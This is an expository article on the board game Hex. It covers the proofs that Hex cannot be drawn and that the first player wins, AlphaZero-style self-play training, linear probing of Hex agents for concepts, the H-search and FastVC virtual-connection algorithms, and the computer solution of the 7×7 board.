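# Solved small-board Hex and concept probing of self-play Hex agents

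## Hex, solved games, self-play agents and probes

Hex is a two-player board game. Each player tries to build an unbroken chain of stones between two opposite sides of a rhombus made of hexagonal cells, and whoever completes a chain first wins. The Danish engineer and poet Piet Hein invented the game in 1942, and the mathematician John Nash rediscovered it at Princeton in 1948. People mostly play on an 11×11 board. For boards up to 9×9, computer scientists have used programs to prove which player wins after each possible first move.

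A neural network trained on Hex by self-play learns to estimate who is winning from the results of its own games, not from proofs. Researchers have examined these networks to see whether their internal activations encode patterns that human players have named. On small boards, they can also compare the networks' estimates with the proven result.

### Rules and coordinates

An N×N board has N² cells. Letters name the columns from the left and numbers name the rows from the top, so a1 is the top-left corner. Each row sits half a cell to the right of the row above it, which gives the board its slant. A cell away from the sides has six neighbours. For example, d4 touches c4 and e4 in its own row, d3 and e3 above, and c5 and d5 below. The slant makes the corners unequal, so a1, in a sharp corner, has two neighbours, while the top-right cell has three. *The Game of Hex and the Brouwer Fixed-Point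 Theorem* (Gale, 1979) recounts that Nash first pictured the same game on a checkerboard, where squares counted as neighbours if they met horizontally, vertically or along one of the two diagonal directions.

Black owns the top and bottom sides of the board and White owns the left and right. The players take turns placing one stone on any empty cell. Stones never move or leave the board. Black moves first unless the text says otherwise. In some of the literature White moves first, which changes only the colours.

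Moving first is a large advantage in Hex, so players usually offset it with the swap rule. One player places the opening stone, and the other then chooses which colour to play. With perfect play, the player who chooses wins, because they can take the winning side after any opening. Solvers are built for the game without the swap rule. The best-studied self-play agents, which Andy Jones trained and published in 2021, also play without it because he wanted to keep his implementation simple.

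### Why there is always exactly one winner

Hex cannot end in a draw. Gale proves this by finding a winning chain on any completely filled board. He treats the top and bottom sides as large black cells and the left and right sides as large white ones. He then follows the lines between cells, starting at the top-left corner, where the black top meets the white left side, and keeping to lines with black on one side and white on the other.

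Three cells meet at every junction of lines. The walker arrives between a black cell and a white cell, so whatever the colour of the third, exactly one of the two onward lines separates black from white, and the route never forks. The walker also never returns to an earlier junction, because three black-white lines would have to meet there, and three cells in two colours have at most two such lines between them. The board has finitely many junctions, so the walk must end, and it can end only at another corner.

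If the route ends at the bottom left, the black cells along it connect top to bottom and Black has won. If it ends at the top right, the white cells along it connect left to right. It cannot end at the bottom right, because the walker has had black on the left all the way and would have to leave there with black on the right.

This shows that at least one player has a chain. It seems even more obvious that the players cannot both have one, because the two chains would have to cross and no cell holds two stones. Gale states this half without proving it. He links it to the Jordan curve theorem, the result that a closed loop divides the plane into an inside and an outside, and mentions that David Lichtenstein had shown him a separate proof by induction on the size of the board.

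Every game of Hex has one winner, so every position has an exact outcome, which is the player who wins from there if both sides play perfectly. The definition works backwards from finished games. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that the opponent loses, and a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins.

### Why the first player wins

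Nash showed that the first player has a winning strategy on any N×N board without the swap rule. His strategy-stealing argument also relies on a lemma, stated in *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (Yang, 2025), that an extra stone of your own colour never hurts you. If your strategy later requires that cell, you already have it and can play elsewhere. Otherwise, the stone does no harm.

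Suppose that White, moving second, had a winning strategy. Black could then place a spare stone anywhere and play as if moving second, using White's strategy reflected across the long diagonal of the board, so that a plan for joining left to right becomes a plan for joining top to bottom. Whenever the strategy's next move is the cell holding the spare stone, Black would play any other empty cell, and the new stone would become the spare. Black would therefore win. Both players cannot win, so White has no winning strategy, and since draws are impossible, Black must have one.

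The reflection works only because the board has equal sides. On an N×(N+1) board, the player with the shorter distance to cover can win even when moving second.

*A hierarchical approach to computer Hex* notes that the proof shows a winning strategy exists but gives the first player no clue about how to win. The instruction to start "anywhere" is a step in an argument from a false assumption, not advice on how to play. *Solving 7 × 7 Hex* (Hayward, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) cites Beck's 1969 proof that opening in a sharp corner, such as a1, loses on any board of size 2×2 or larger. Nash's theorem establishes only that at least one of the N² openings wins.

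### What it means to solve a game

Game theorists distinguish three degrees of solution. An ultra-weak solution proves who wins from the starting position but need not provide a strategy. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves this result from the start against any opponent and that a computer can carry out with reasonable resources. A strong solution provides the result and such a strategy for every legal position, including those that perfect play never reaches.

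Nash's argument solves Hex ultra-weakly for every N. Hayward and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call a position solved if the winner is known and explicitly solved if a winning strategy is known, so the empty board of arbitrary size is solved but not explicitly solved.

The difference between weak and strong solutions matters when checking a neural network. A weak solution contains the winner's correct reply to whatever the loser tries, but it need not cover positions in which the winner has already blundered, and self-play games contain many of those. In practice, researchers run a solver on each position they care about. The 7×7 board has roughly 10²² positions, too many for a plain exhaustive search, but according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), the Hex program MoHex finds the exact outcome of most of them in less than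 a minute on average. Its output is only a win or a loss, not the number of moves the win will take.

This does not scale to large boards. Reisch (1981) proved in *Hex ist PSPACE-vollständig* that deciding who wins an arbitrary position on an N×N board is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long that takes. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be translated efficiently into a Hex position. A fast method for all Hex positions would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and hardly any complexity theorist believes that one exists. Consistent with this, the solver of Hayward and colleagues takes time exponential in the number of cells in the worst case.

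The theorem concerns how the difficulty of Hex grows with board size. It makes it unlikely that a network of modest size could judge every position correctly as boards get larger. It doesn't limit what a program can do on a fixed board such as 7×7, and it leaves open whether some simple strategy wins from the empty board at every size.

### How an AlphaZero-style agent learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that starts from random play and is given only the rules of its game. Its core is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, which takes a position s and produces two outputs. The policy head gives p, a probability for each move, and the value head gives v, an estimate of the final result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain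 win.

Before each move, the agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many lines of play, rather than choosing a move directly from p. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree of possible continuations, favoring moves that have few visits so far, a high probability from the network, and high values in earlier simulations. After the simulations, the visit counts for the moves at the current position give new move probabilities, π. These are usually better than p because they take account of what happens several moves later.

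The agent picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends, and the rules then supply the result z: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and in other games 0 for a draw. Every position from the game now has two targets, π for the policy head and z for the value head. Training adjusts θ by gradient descent to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. In the second, π·log p multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability and sums over moves. The minus sign makes this term smallest when p equals π. The third term penalises large parameters, and the constant c sets how strongly. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets for the next round of training.

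The exact outcome appears nowhere in this loop. The target z records who won a game between two copies of an imperfect player. Suppose the player to move wins three quarters of the self-play games that pass through some position. The squared error is then smallest at v = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, but the position's exact outcome could be either +1 or −1. Better play should narrow the gap, but even very strong play does not guarantee that it closes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares standard AlphaZero with exact solutions of Connect Four and of Chomp, a game of biting pieces off a bar with one poisoned square. The agents learned to play both games strongly but were still far from agreeing consistently with the solutions.

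### Reading a network with a linear probe

Self-play agents are trained without being given the patterns that Hex players learn as beginners. The simplest is the bridge, two stones of one colour with two empty cells between them, either of which completes the link. If a trained network represents the bridge, it does so somewhere in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a given board and passes to the next.

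A linear probe tests whether a network's activations encode a given pattern on the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) borrowed the technique from research on language models and applied it to Jones's Hex agents in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. The researcher collects boards with and without the pattern, labels them, runs each through the trained network, and records the activations h of one layer. A separate classifier then learns weights w and a constant b, while the network stays fixed, such that w·h + b is positive when the pattern is present and negative when it is absent. If the classifier does well on boards it was not trained on, the layer carries the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

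The probe is limited to a weighted sum so that its success is evidence about the network. The raw board already determines whether it contains a bridge, so a powerful enough classifier could learn to spot bridges by itself. A weighted sum of single cells cannot in general detect a bridge that may lie anywhere on the board. If a weighted sum of a later layer's activations can, the layers before it have computed some of what is needed to detect the bridge. Even a linear classifier may learn accidental regularities in the boards, so Lovering and colleagues also trained control probes on boards with scrambled cells.

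Decoding a label does not show that the network uses it. For example, a layer could copy the colour of d4 into one of its activations while every later layer gives that activation a weight of zero. A probe could then read the colour of d4 perfectly, but removing the copy would not change the agent's moves. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they also gave the agent constructed positions that it could win only by playing the moves a pattern requires. These positions test whether the agent can act on the pattern, but not whether the activations behind the probe's success produce the moves. Answering that question would require altering those activations and checking whether the play changes, and the researchers say they ran no such counterfactual study.

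Hex suits this kind of work because a solver can prove who wins a position on a small board, so the network's value can be checked against the correct answer. The effects of many Hex patterns can also be proved. For example, a bridge guarantees a connection whatever the opponent does, whereas a chess concept such as king safety rests on the judgement of strong players.

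## Virtual connections and the algorithms that find them

Two groups of stones can be safely joined before they touch. In a bridge between black stones at a1 and b2, for example, Black plays a2 if White plays b1, and b1 if White plays a2, so Black need not complete the link until White intrudes.

A stone in the middle of the board has six possible bridge partners. For d4, they are c3, e2, f3, e5, c6 and b5. Bridging from d4 to c6 advances two rows with one stone, so a player who bridges down the board needs about half as many moves as one who places each stone next to the last.

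A program that recognises these links can stop well before either player has a complete chain. If a series of them connects Black's two sides of the board, Black has won, even if most of the board is empty.

### What counts as a connection

Anshelevich (2000), in *The Game of Hex*, treated the search for such links as automatic theorem proving, in which a program starts from trivial connections and deduces larger ones. His longer account, *A hierarchical approach to computer Hex*, gives the definitions that later solvers adopted. The definitions are written for Black, and White's are the same with the colours exchanged.

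Let x and y be the two things Black wants to join. Each can be an empty cell, a group of touching black stones, or a black side of the board, which behaves like a long black stone. Let A be a set of empty cells that includes neither x nor y. In the sub-game (x, A, y), Black tries to join x to y, White tries to prevent it, and both may play only in A.

- The sub-game is a virtual connection if Black wins it even when White moves first.
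- It is a semi-connection if Black wins it when moving first but not when White moves first.

The set A is the carrier. For the bridge between a1 and b2, the carrier is {b1, a2}. If White already holds a2, the bridge is reduced to a semi-connection with carrier {b1}, because whoever plays b1 first decides whether a1 and b2 connect. Later authors usually drop the second half of the semi-connection definition and require only that Black can win by moving first. The difference rarely matters, since a program that has found a virtual connection does not need the weaker guarantee.

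Black can join x and y by answering each White move inside the carrier A with another move inside A, even if White fills the rest of the board. Adding cells to a carrier preserves this guarantee, but larger carriers are harder to combine with others, so programs look for minimal carriers, where removing any cell would lose the guarantee.

Anshelevich also gives each virtual connection a depth, which is the number of moves by both players needed to complete it if White moves first, Black tries to finish it as quickly as possible and White tries to delay it. Two touching cells have depth 0 and a bridge has depth 2. A program that finds a connection of depth 20 can therefore predict 20 moves ahead that Black can complete it.

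The most valuable virtual connection joins Black's two sides, because Black then wins even if White moves next. With a semi-connection between the sides, Black wins if Black moves next. By Nash's theorem, the empty N×N board is a semi-connection between Black's sides.

### Two rules for building connections

Anshelevich's algorithm, H-search, builds large connections from small ones with two deduction rules.

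The AND-rule joins connections in series. Suppose (x, A, u) and (u, B, y) are virtual connections that meet at u. Their carriers A and B must have no cell in common, x must not lie in B, and y must not lie in A. The result depends on what is at u:

- If u is a black stone, group or side, (x, A ∪ B, y) is a virtual connection.
- If u is empty, (x, A ∪ {u} ∪ B, y) is a semi-connection.

When u is black, each White move can attack only one of the two links, and Black repairs that link inside its carrier. When u is empty, Black must first play there, so the result is only a semi-connection.

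The AND-rule requires disjoint carriers because a white stone in a shared cell would attack both links, and Black has only one reply. Sometimes one reply is enough, as in the pattern players call the wheel, with black stones at d4, e5 and c6. Each pair forms a bridge, and all three bridges need d5. If White plays d5, Black can play e4 to join d4 to e5, and c6 then links to that chain through either c5 or d6. So the AND-rule cannot prove a connection when the carriers overlap, but the connection may still hold.

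The OR-rule combines several semi-connections between the same x and y into a virtual connection. It applies when no single cell belongs to all of their carriers, although some of the carriers may overlap. The union of these carriers is the carrier of the virtual connection. Wherever White plays, at least one semi-connection is untouched, and Black can secure the link by playing first in it.

The 3×3 board needs both rules. Black opens at b2, which touches b1 and c1 in the top row and a3 and b3 in the bottom row.

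1. The top side touches b1, and b1 touches b2. These are virtual connections with empty carriers. Since b1 is empty, the AND-rule gives a semi-connection from the top to b2 with carrier {b1}.
2. The same reasoning through c1 gives a semi-connection with carrier {c1}.
3. The two carriers have no common cell, so the OR-rule gives a virtual connection from the top to b2 with carrier {b1, c1}.
4. The same three steps below the stone give a virtual connection from b2 to the bottom with carrier {a3, b3}.
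5. The carriers {b1, c1} and {a3, b3} are disjoint and b2 is black, so the AND-rule joins the top to the bottom.

White is to move and cannot stop Black, so the centre opening wins. The proof uses four of the eight empty cells and covers every continuation without listing any of them.

H-search applies this kind of reasoning to the whole board. It starts with all pairs of neighbouring cells as its first connections. It then applies the two rules wherever their conditions hold, adds the results to its lists, and repeats with the old and new connections together. It stops when a round produces nothing new or when it has found a connection between a player's two sides.

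H-search is quick on long, regular connections because it never plays them out. Playing out a chain of n bridges would require a search 2n moves deep, but the longest connection H-search has found roughly doubles in length with each round. Anshelevich shows that the number of rule applications needed for such a chain grows only polynomially with the number of empty cells.

### Edge templates

The second-row link in the 3×3 example is an edge template, a fixed pattern that guarantees a connection from a stone to a side. The third-row version requires applying the rules once more. An example is a black stone at c2 on a 4×4 board, where row 2 is the third row from the bottom.

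Black could continue at b3, which touches c2 and reaches the bottom through a4 or b4. This gives a semi-connection from c2 to the bottom with carrier {b3, a4, b4}. Black could instead continue at d3, which forms a bridge with c2 through d2 and c3 and reaches the bottom through c4 or d4. This gives a second semi-connection with carrier {d3, d2, c3, c4, d4}. The two carriers share no cells, so by the OR-rule c2 has a virtual connection to the bottom. Its carrier has eight cells: d2 in row 2, b3 to d3 in row 3, and a4 to d4 in row 4.

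The stone at c2 also connects to the top through c1 or d1, and neither cell is in the carrier of its connection to the bottom. The AND-rule therefore combines the two connections into one from top to bottom, so opening at c2 wins on the 4×4 board.

Edge templates grow quickly as the stone gets further from the edge. The fourth-row template in *A hierarchical approach to computer Hex* needs 19 empty cells and has depth 10. Anshelevich's proof ends by combining three semi-connections. Two begin with the cells directly below the stone, and one begins with a bridge. Any two of the three carriers overlap, in one case by a single cell, but no cell lies in all three, so a program that combined semi-connections only in pairs would not complete this proof.

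### Crescents, trapezoids and spans

Players learned many of these patterns by name before programs derived them. Seymour's online strategy guide *Hex* lists the crescent, the trapezoid and the span among the interior templates, which work anywhere on the board. Each of these three has four black stones and a few empty cells, and White cannot separate the stones even by moving first. Lovering and colleagues later used them, along with the bridge and two edge templates, as concepts to look for inside a network.

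Such patterns follow the OR-rule closely. The span, for example, has one critical empty cell at the bottom. If White plays anywhere else in the pattern, Black takes that cell and joins the two halves. If White takes it, Black plays a stone that forms a bridge with each half. Black thus has two semi-connections that do not depend on the same cell. In the crescent, White can intrude on four cells, and some of Black's replies leave a chain of three stones with a bridge to the fourth.

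A template includes its empty cells as well as its stones. If White occupies one of those cells and Black plays elsewhere, Black may lose the connection. Seymour's templates contain no unnecessary cells, so Black must answer every intrusion to keep the connection. This gives White forcing moves, which can matter a great deal elsewhere on the board.

A virtual connection in Anshelevich's sense concerns only one pair of ends. If two Black stones each have a virtual connection to the same edge but the carriers overlap, White might be able to cut off one of them. *Hex templates*, an online catalogue, therefore marks the patterns in which Black can connect both stones at the same time.

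### Ladders, bottlenecks and escapes

A ladder is a run of forced moves along an edge. In one of Seymour's examples, on an 8×8 board, Black has a stone at e6 and wants to reach the bottom. White has stones on both sides of it, at d6 and f6, and another below it at d8. This shape is called a bottleneck. Black can play e7, which threatens to reach the bottom at e8, so White must play e8. Black continues at f7, and White must answer at f8. Then Black plays g7, and White answers at g8.

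Black fails despite choosing every move. Each White reply extends a White chain along the bottom row, and if Black continues until the board runs out, that chain helps to join White's sides, so the bottleneck favours the defender.

Now suppose Black already had a stone at g7, with f8 and g8 empty. The ladder starts the same way, with e7 and e8. When Black plays f7, the new stone touches g7, and White cannot block both f8 and g8. A stone placed like g7 is called a ladder escape.

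With an escape in place, the ladder is an ordinary virtual connection that H-search can find. After playing e7, Black can drop to e8, a semi-connection with carrier {e8}. Black can also step to f7, which touches the escape stone and gives a semi-connection with carrier {f7, f8, g8}. The carriers are disjoint, so e7 is connected to the bottom by the OR-rule. If the escape is one column further away, the same argument applies and the carrier grows by two cells. Anshelevich proves a ladder this way with a 14-cell carrier and depth 14.

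So the same local shape can lead to a dead end or a guaranteed connection, depending on a stone that may be many columns away. Experienced players therefore place potential escapes early. Once the ladder has started, a move at the far end that doesn't force a reply is usually too late, because White uses the free turn to block.

The exception is an escape that also makes a threat. In another of Seymour's examples, on a 9×9 board, Black intrudes at c8 into a White bridge and White saves the bridge by playing c7, so Black gains a stone at c8 without losing a turn. The ladder then runs left with f8, e9, e8 and d9, and Black's next move at d8 connects to the escape at c8.

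### What H-search misses

H-search deduces only real connections, but it does not find all of them. *A hierarchical approach to computer Hex* gives a counterexample with two black stones and two separate, equivalent regions between them. If White intrudes in one region, Black plays cell b in the other. This forces White to reply at cell c, and Black then completes the connection from cell d. Black can do this in either region, so each contains a semi-connection and together they form a virtual connection. Anshelevich used a program to check that no combination of the two rules proves either semi-connection.

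The proof depends on a limit of the AND-rule, the only rule that produces semi-connections. The rule needs a first move with virtual connections to both ends, and those connections must not share any cells. In the counterexample, Black's first move works because it forces White's reply and prepares a second move, and no pair of virtual connections on separate cells can represent that.

In 2010 Philip Henderson, Broderick Arneson and Ryan Hayward introduced XH-search, which adds a crossing rule to the AND- and OR-rules. The new rule finds braids, their name for connections built from smaller connections that overlap. *Stronger Virtual Connections in Hex* (Pawlewicz, Hayward and colleagues, 2015) lists it among several extensions of H-search. Anshelevich had already described generalised rules that find every connection, but he said nobody had implemented them and their practical value was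 unclear.

No fast method is likely to find every virtual connection. Black has a virtual connection between the two black sides exactly when Black wins with White to move. An algorithm that found all virtual connections would therefore determine the winner of any Hex position, a problem Reisch proved to be PSPACE-complete. A practical program has to miss some connections and use ordinary search to make up for them.

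Anshelevich's program, Hexy, searched a few moves ahead and ran H-search at each position it evaluated. To score a position, it modelled the board as two electrical circuits, one for each player. In Black's circuit, black stones were perfect conductors, white stones were breaks, and Black's virtual connections were extra wires. White's circuit was built the same way with the colours reversed. Hexy then compared the resistance between Black's sides in the first circuit with the resistance between White's sides in the second.

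On a 10×10 board, Hexy played best when it searched three moves ahead and kept up to 20 minimal virtual connections for each pair of ends. This version was clearly stronger than one that searched six moves ahead but used only the links between neighbouring cells. Anshelevich counted a version as superior if it won at least eight games of a ten-game match, which a program would do by luck against an equal opponent in about one match in 18. This is a loose test, but other results support the same conclusion. Hexy won the gold medal at the Computer Olympiad in London in August 2000, where it beat Queenbee, a program built around much larger searches, by four games to none.

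### Too many connections: FastVC Search

H-search can also find far more connections than a program can use. Pawlewicz and colleagues give an 11×11 position in which the rules can derive 696,901 virtual connections and 4,550,587 semi-connections for Black. Computing them took eight minutes, and a solver may need to repeat the calculation at hundreds of thousands of positions.

The AND-rule causes much of this growth. In the same position, there are 60 virtual connections from b7 to d7 and 266 from d7 to i8. Most of the 15,960 possible pairs have disjoint carriers, and they yield 14,238 different semi-connections from b7 to i8 through d7. The OR-rule then combines subsets of these semi-connections. Because k semi-connections have 2^k subsets, earlier programs tried only three or four semi-connections at a time.

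Pawlewicz and colleagues propose FastVC Search, an algorithm that applies the OR-rule simultaneously to all the semi-connections between two ends. Once the program has found a virtual connection with carrier C, another connection whose carrier contains all of C plus other cells is useless, so any useful new one must avoid at least one cell of C. The program picks such a cell and discards the semi-connections that use it. If the remaining carriers still have no cell common to all of them, their union gives a new virtual connection. The program repeats this with other cells until it has found every minimal connection that the OR-rule can provide.

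This solves the problem of choosing subsets but can still produce too many results. The fastest version therefore keeps a new virtual connection only if it shrinks the set of cells shared by all known connections between the same ends. The rule is sensible because White can do most damage by playing in a cell they all share. With this rule, the program never stores more connections for a pair of ends than there are cells on the board.

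Pawlewicz and colleagues tested the engines inside a solver on the ten hardest 8×8 openings and on six 11×11 positions from the 2011 Computer Olympiad. The table gives average solving times and, in brackets, the average number of times the solver computed connections.

| Connection engine | 8×8 openings | 11×11 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard H-search | 4,819 s (355,322) | 10,834 s (203,820) |
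| New engine, all connections | 2,015 s (183,144) | 5,099 s (140,475) |
| New engine, fast version | 1,695 s (295,163) | 3,185 s (244,791) |

The fast version was 2.8 times as fast as the standard engine on the 8×8 openings and 3.4 times as fast on the 11×11 positions. On the 11×11 set it examined 20% more positions than the standard engine, but spent so much less time on each that the total time fell by about 70%. The version that kept all connections examined the fewest positions but took longer than the fast version. The fast version is not always faster, and the researchers show a position in which it misses a White semi-connection from side to side, so the solver takes longer.

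Some of the gain came from ordinary programming. When the researchers added only the new OR-rule to the old engine, the 8×8 openings took slightly longer, at 5,442 seconds, although the solver examined fewer positions. Most new carriers are larger versions of known ones, so a quicker way to reject them helped more at that stage, cutting the average from 4,946 to 3,926 seconds.

Better connections helped the player MoHex but hurt another, Wolve. The researchers compared versions of both in a tournament of 13,680 games on the 11×11 board, at ten seconds a move. For MoHex, which uses MCTS, the new engine raised its rating from 37 to 111 Elo when a solver ran alongside it, enough to win about 60% of games against the older version. Wolve, which uses an electrical evaluation like Hexy's, got worse. Its best version, with the old engine, rated 85, and none with the new engine rated above 33. The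 researchers suspect that the electrical evaluation compares positions at different depths badly, so the extra speed let Wolve search deeper and act on more of the evaluation's errors.

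## Solving the 7×7 board, 2003 to 2005

In 2003 six researchers at the University of Alberta presented the first program to solve positions on a 7×7 board. By combining H-search with a search through possible moves, it solved all 49 openings and could find the outcome of any other 7×7 position.

### Earlier solutions

*Playing and Solving the Game of Hex* (Henderson, 2010) credits Enderton with a program that solved every 6×6 opening in 1995. In 2000, Jack van Rijswijck's program could solve any 6×6 position. It used an evaluation function designed for Hex and alpha-beta search, which abandons a line of play once it can no longer affect the choice of move. The program was not strong enough to solve the 7×7 board.

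Jing Yang solved the 7×7 board by hand in 2001. His decomposition method divides the board into separate local patterns, so one small strategy answers a large group of the opponent's moves. The solution uses more than 40 templates, and its proof takes 12 pages of case analysis. By 2002 Yang and his collaborators had solved 17 of the 49 openings, and by 2003 he had also solved central openings on the 8×8 and 9×9 boards.

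Noshita (2005) simplified this kind of proof with the union-connection, which guarantees that x will join at least one of y and z without specifying which one. He used it to give two 7×7 winning strategies that are easy to verify and a new proof that the first player wins on the 8×8 board.

Hand proofs like these depend on someone finding a good decomposition for each opening, so a program that handles any position needs a more general method. Ryan Hayward began work on such a program in 2001, according to Hayward and Toft, and Yngvi Björnsson wrote the first version with help from Michael Johanson, Nathan Po and van Rijswijck. Van Rijswijck had come to Hex in the 1990s through a student project, when he and a classmate tried to train a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning.

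### The mustplay region

Suppose it is White's turn and Black has a semi-connection between the top and bottom sides, with carrier C. If White plays outside C, the cells Black needs stay empty, so Black makes the first move of the semi-connection and wins. White must therefore play inside C.

If Black has several winning semi-connections, with carriers C₁ to Cₖ, White's move has to interfere with all of them. The only moves worth considering are in

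M = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ

M is White's mustplay region. Every move outside it loses, while a move inside it may win or lose. If M is empty, White has already lost, and the OR-rule gives Black a virtual connection from top to bottom. Hayward and colleagues trace the idea to a 1977 manuscript by the mathematician Claude Berge.

The 3×3 board is large enough to show the rule at work. Black opens at a2, which touches a1 and b1 in the top row and a3 in the bottom row. White has eight possible replies. If White did nothing, Black could win in at least three ways:

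- Black plays a3 and reaches the bottom, while a2 reaches the top through a1 or b1. The carrier is {a1, b1, a3}.
- Black plays b2, which reaches the top through b1 or c1 and the bottom through a3 or b3. The carrier is {b1, c1, b2, a3, b3}.
- Black plays b2, but relies on a1 (next to a2) or c1 (next to b2) to reach the top. The carrier is {a1, c1, b2, a3, b3}.

Only a3 belongs to all three carriers, so the other seven replies lose and White has one move left to try.

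After White plays a3, Black answers at c2. This stone can reach the bottom through b3 or c3. It can reach the top through c1, or by playing b2 to join a2, which can reach the top through a1 or b1. Black therefore wins, and the carrier is all seven cells that were empty after White's move. It doesn't contain a3, so the four carriers have no cell in common. White therefore has no winning reply, and a2 is a winning opening on the 3×3 board.

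### The algorithm step by step

The same thing happens on larger boards whenever a move fails. Suppose White plays m and Black wins. Black then has a winning semi-connection whose carrier cannot include m, since White has a stone there. Removing that stone leaves the semi-connection intact, so it existed before White moved. Any other White move outside its carrier therefore also loses.

Van Rijswijck described a search based on this observation in 2002 but did not implement it. Hayward and colleagues combined it with H-search and some rules for simplifying the board. Their algorithm solves a position as follows:

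1. Add stones to certain empty cells that one player effectively owns already.
2. Run H-search. If the player to move has a winning semi-connection, or the opponent has a winning virtual connection, return that connection and stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the mustplay region M from the opponent's winning semi-connections. If H-search has found none, let M be all the empty cells. Remove moves that cannot be better than some other available move.
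4. Choose a cell m in M, play there, and solve the new position by the same procedure.
5. If m wins, add m to the carrier of the winning virtual connection. The result is a winning semi-connection for the player to move, so return it and stop.
6. If m loses, remove from M every cell outside the opponent's newly found carrier, including m itself. Go back to step 4 if any cells remain.
7. If M is empty, the player to move has lost. Return the union of the opponent's carriers as a winning virtual connection.

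The procedure can solve any position because, if H-search finds nothing, the search can continue until a player has completed a chain. H-search usually makes this unnecessary. The search passes each connection it proves back to the previous position, so it discovers connections that the AND- and OR-rules miss.

Hayward and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with the 7×7 opening b6. After the first two steps, Black has two winning semi-connections whose carriers share 13 cells, so White has 13 replies to consider instead of 48. The solver first tries c4 and finds that Black wins with a carrier that contains neither c4 nor b5, which eliminates both replies and leaves 11. It continues until it has 11 Black semi-connections with no cell in common, and their union proves that b6 wins.

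The whole proof used a search tree of 197 nodes, each a position the solver examined. In one position, the solver tried d2, which lost, before f2, which won. Trying f2 first would have cut the tree to 97 nodes.

Move order matters because the solver can stop searching a position once it finds one winning move. According to Henderson, when H-search had found winning semi-connections for the opponent, the solver ordered moves by the size of the mustplay region and broke ties with an electrical evaluation like the one in Hexy. Otherwise, it used only the electrical evaluation.

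Choosing what to return in step 7 is also difficult. A smaller carrier is more useful because it excludes more moves in earlier positions. Ideally, the solver would pick a few of the opponent's semi-connections that have no cell common to all of them and whose union is as small as possible. Michael Saks proved that the decision version of this problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always finds the smallest union.

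### Dead, captured and dominated cells

Step 1 fills in cells without changing who wins. The simplest cells to fill are dead cells. An empty cell is dead if its colour cannot affect who wins, however the players fill the rest of the board. Equivalently, no minimal winning chain for either player can include it.

For example, suppose Black has stones at d3, e3, e4 and d5, which form one chain and all touch the empty cell d4. The only other cells touching d4 are c4 and c5. A Black stone at d4 would connect the chain to those two cells, but both already touch it. White could use d4 to link c4 and c5, but they are already adjacent. Neither player gains by playing at d4, so the solver may give it either colour.

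Henderson and Hayward note in *A handicap strategy for Hex* (2015) that identifying dead cells is co-NP-complete on planar graphs, a class that includes Hex boards. A fast method for finding every dead cell is therefore unlikely, so programs look for small local patterns instead.

A set of empty cells is captured by Black if Black can answer every White move inside it so that each cell ends up either black or dead. The standard example is a triangle at the edge of the board, which players call the useless triangle because it is useless to the opponent. Black has a stone at d2, and the two cells above it, d1 and e1, are empty:

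- If White plays d1, Black plays e1. The white stone now has the black stones at e1 and d2 and Black's top side around it, and its other two neighbours, c1 and c2, touch each other. It is dead for the same reason as d4 above.
- If White plays e1, Black plays d1, and the white stone is dead because f1 and e2 touch each other.

White therefore gains nothing by playing in the triangle, and the solver can put black stones on both cells at once, a step researchers call fill-in.

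Fill-in does not change who wins the position. If Black wins the original position, Black also wins with the extra stones, because extra black stones never hurt Black. Conversely, if Black has a winning strategy on the filled-in board, Black can follow it on the original board and answer any White move in the captured set with the reply that makes it harmless. So Black wins one position exactly when Black wins the other. Since every Hex position has one winner, the same holds for White.

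The triangle also rules out some moves when all three of its cells are empty. If Black plays the tip, d2, Black captures d1 and e1 as well. Playing d1 or e1 instead cannot be better than owning all three cells, so d2 dominates both, meaning that if either wins, d2 wins too. Black can therefore ignore d1 and e1 when looking for a winning move, which is one of the removals in step 3.

Fill-in shrinks the search by making connections easier to find and their carriers smaller. In the 3×3 example, the stone at a2 is the tip of a triangle with a1 and b1. Once the solver colours those cells black, a2 is joined to the top, and the semi-connection through a3 has the carrier {a3}. From this one connection, the solver can conclude that White must play a3, whereas without fill-in it needed three connections. The solver still has to add a1 and b1 to any carrier that relies on them before returning it,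 because Black may need to reply there in a real game.

The 7×7 solver filled in cells only in these edge triangles. Researchers have since found many more patterns, and *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) added new kinds of fill-in.

### Which openings win

Of the 49 openings on the 7×7 board, 27 win and 22 lose. Black moves first and connects top to bottom:

| Row | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
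|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loss | loss | loss | loss | loss | loss | win |
| 2 | loss | loss | win | loss | win | win | win |
| 3 | loss | win | win | win | win | win | loss |
| 4 | win | win | win | win | win | win | win |
| 5 | loss | win | win | win | win | win | loss |
| 6 | win | win | win | loss | win | loss | loss |
| 7 | win | loss | loss | loss | loss | loss | loss |

The table looks the same after a half-turn, as it must, because a half-turn leaves each player with the same pair of sides. Hayward and colleagues solved all 49 openings separately, and their solver did not treat rotated positions as equivalent, so the agreement between the 24 pairs is a modest check on the program.

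Most winning openings are central, but distance from the centre does not reliably predict whether an opening wins. The opening at d2 loses, although its neighbours c2 and e2 both win. Of the four corners, only a7 and g1 win.

For each of the 22 losing openings, the solver also recorded a winning reply for White, and a University of Alberta page lists these replies. Seven are at b6, and 16, including those seven, are on the short diagonal, which runs from a7 to g1. Other replies may also win, since the solver stopped at the first one it found.

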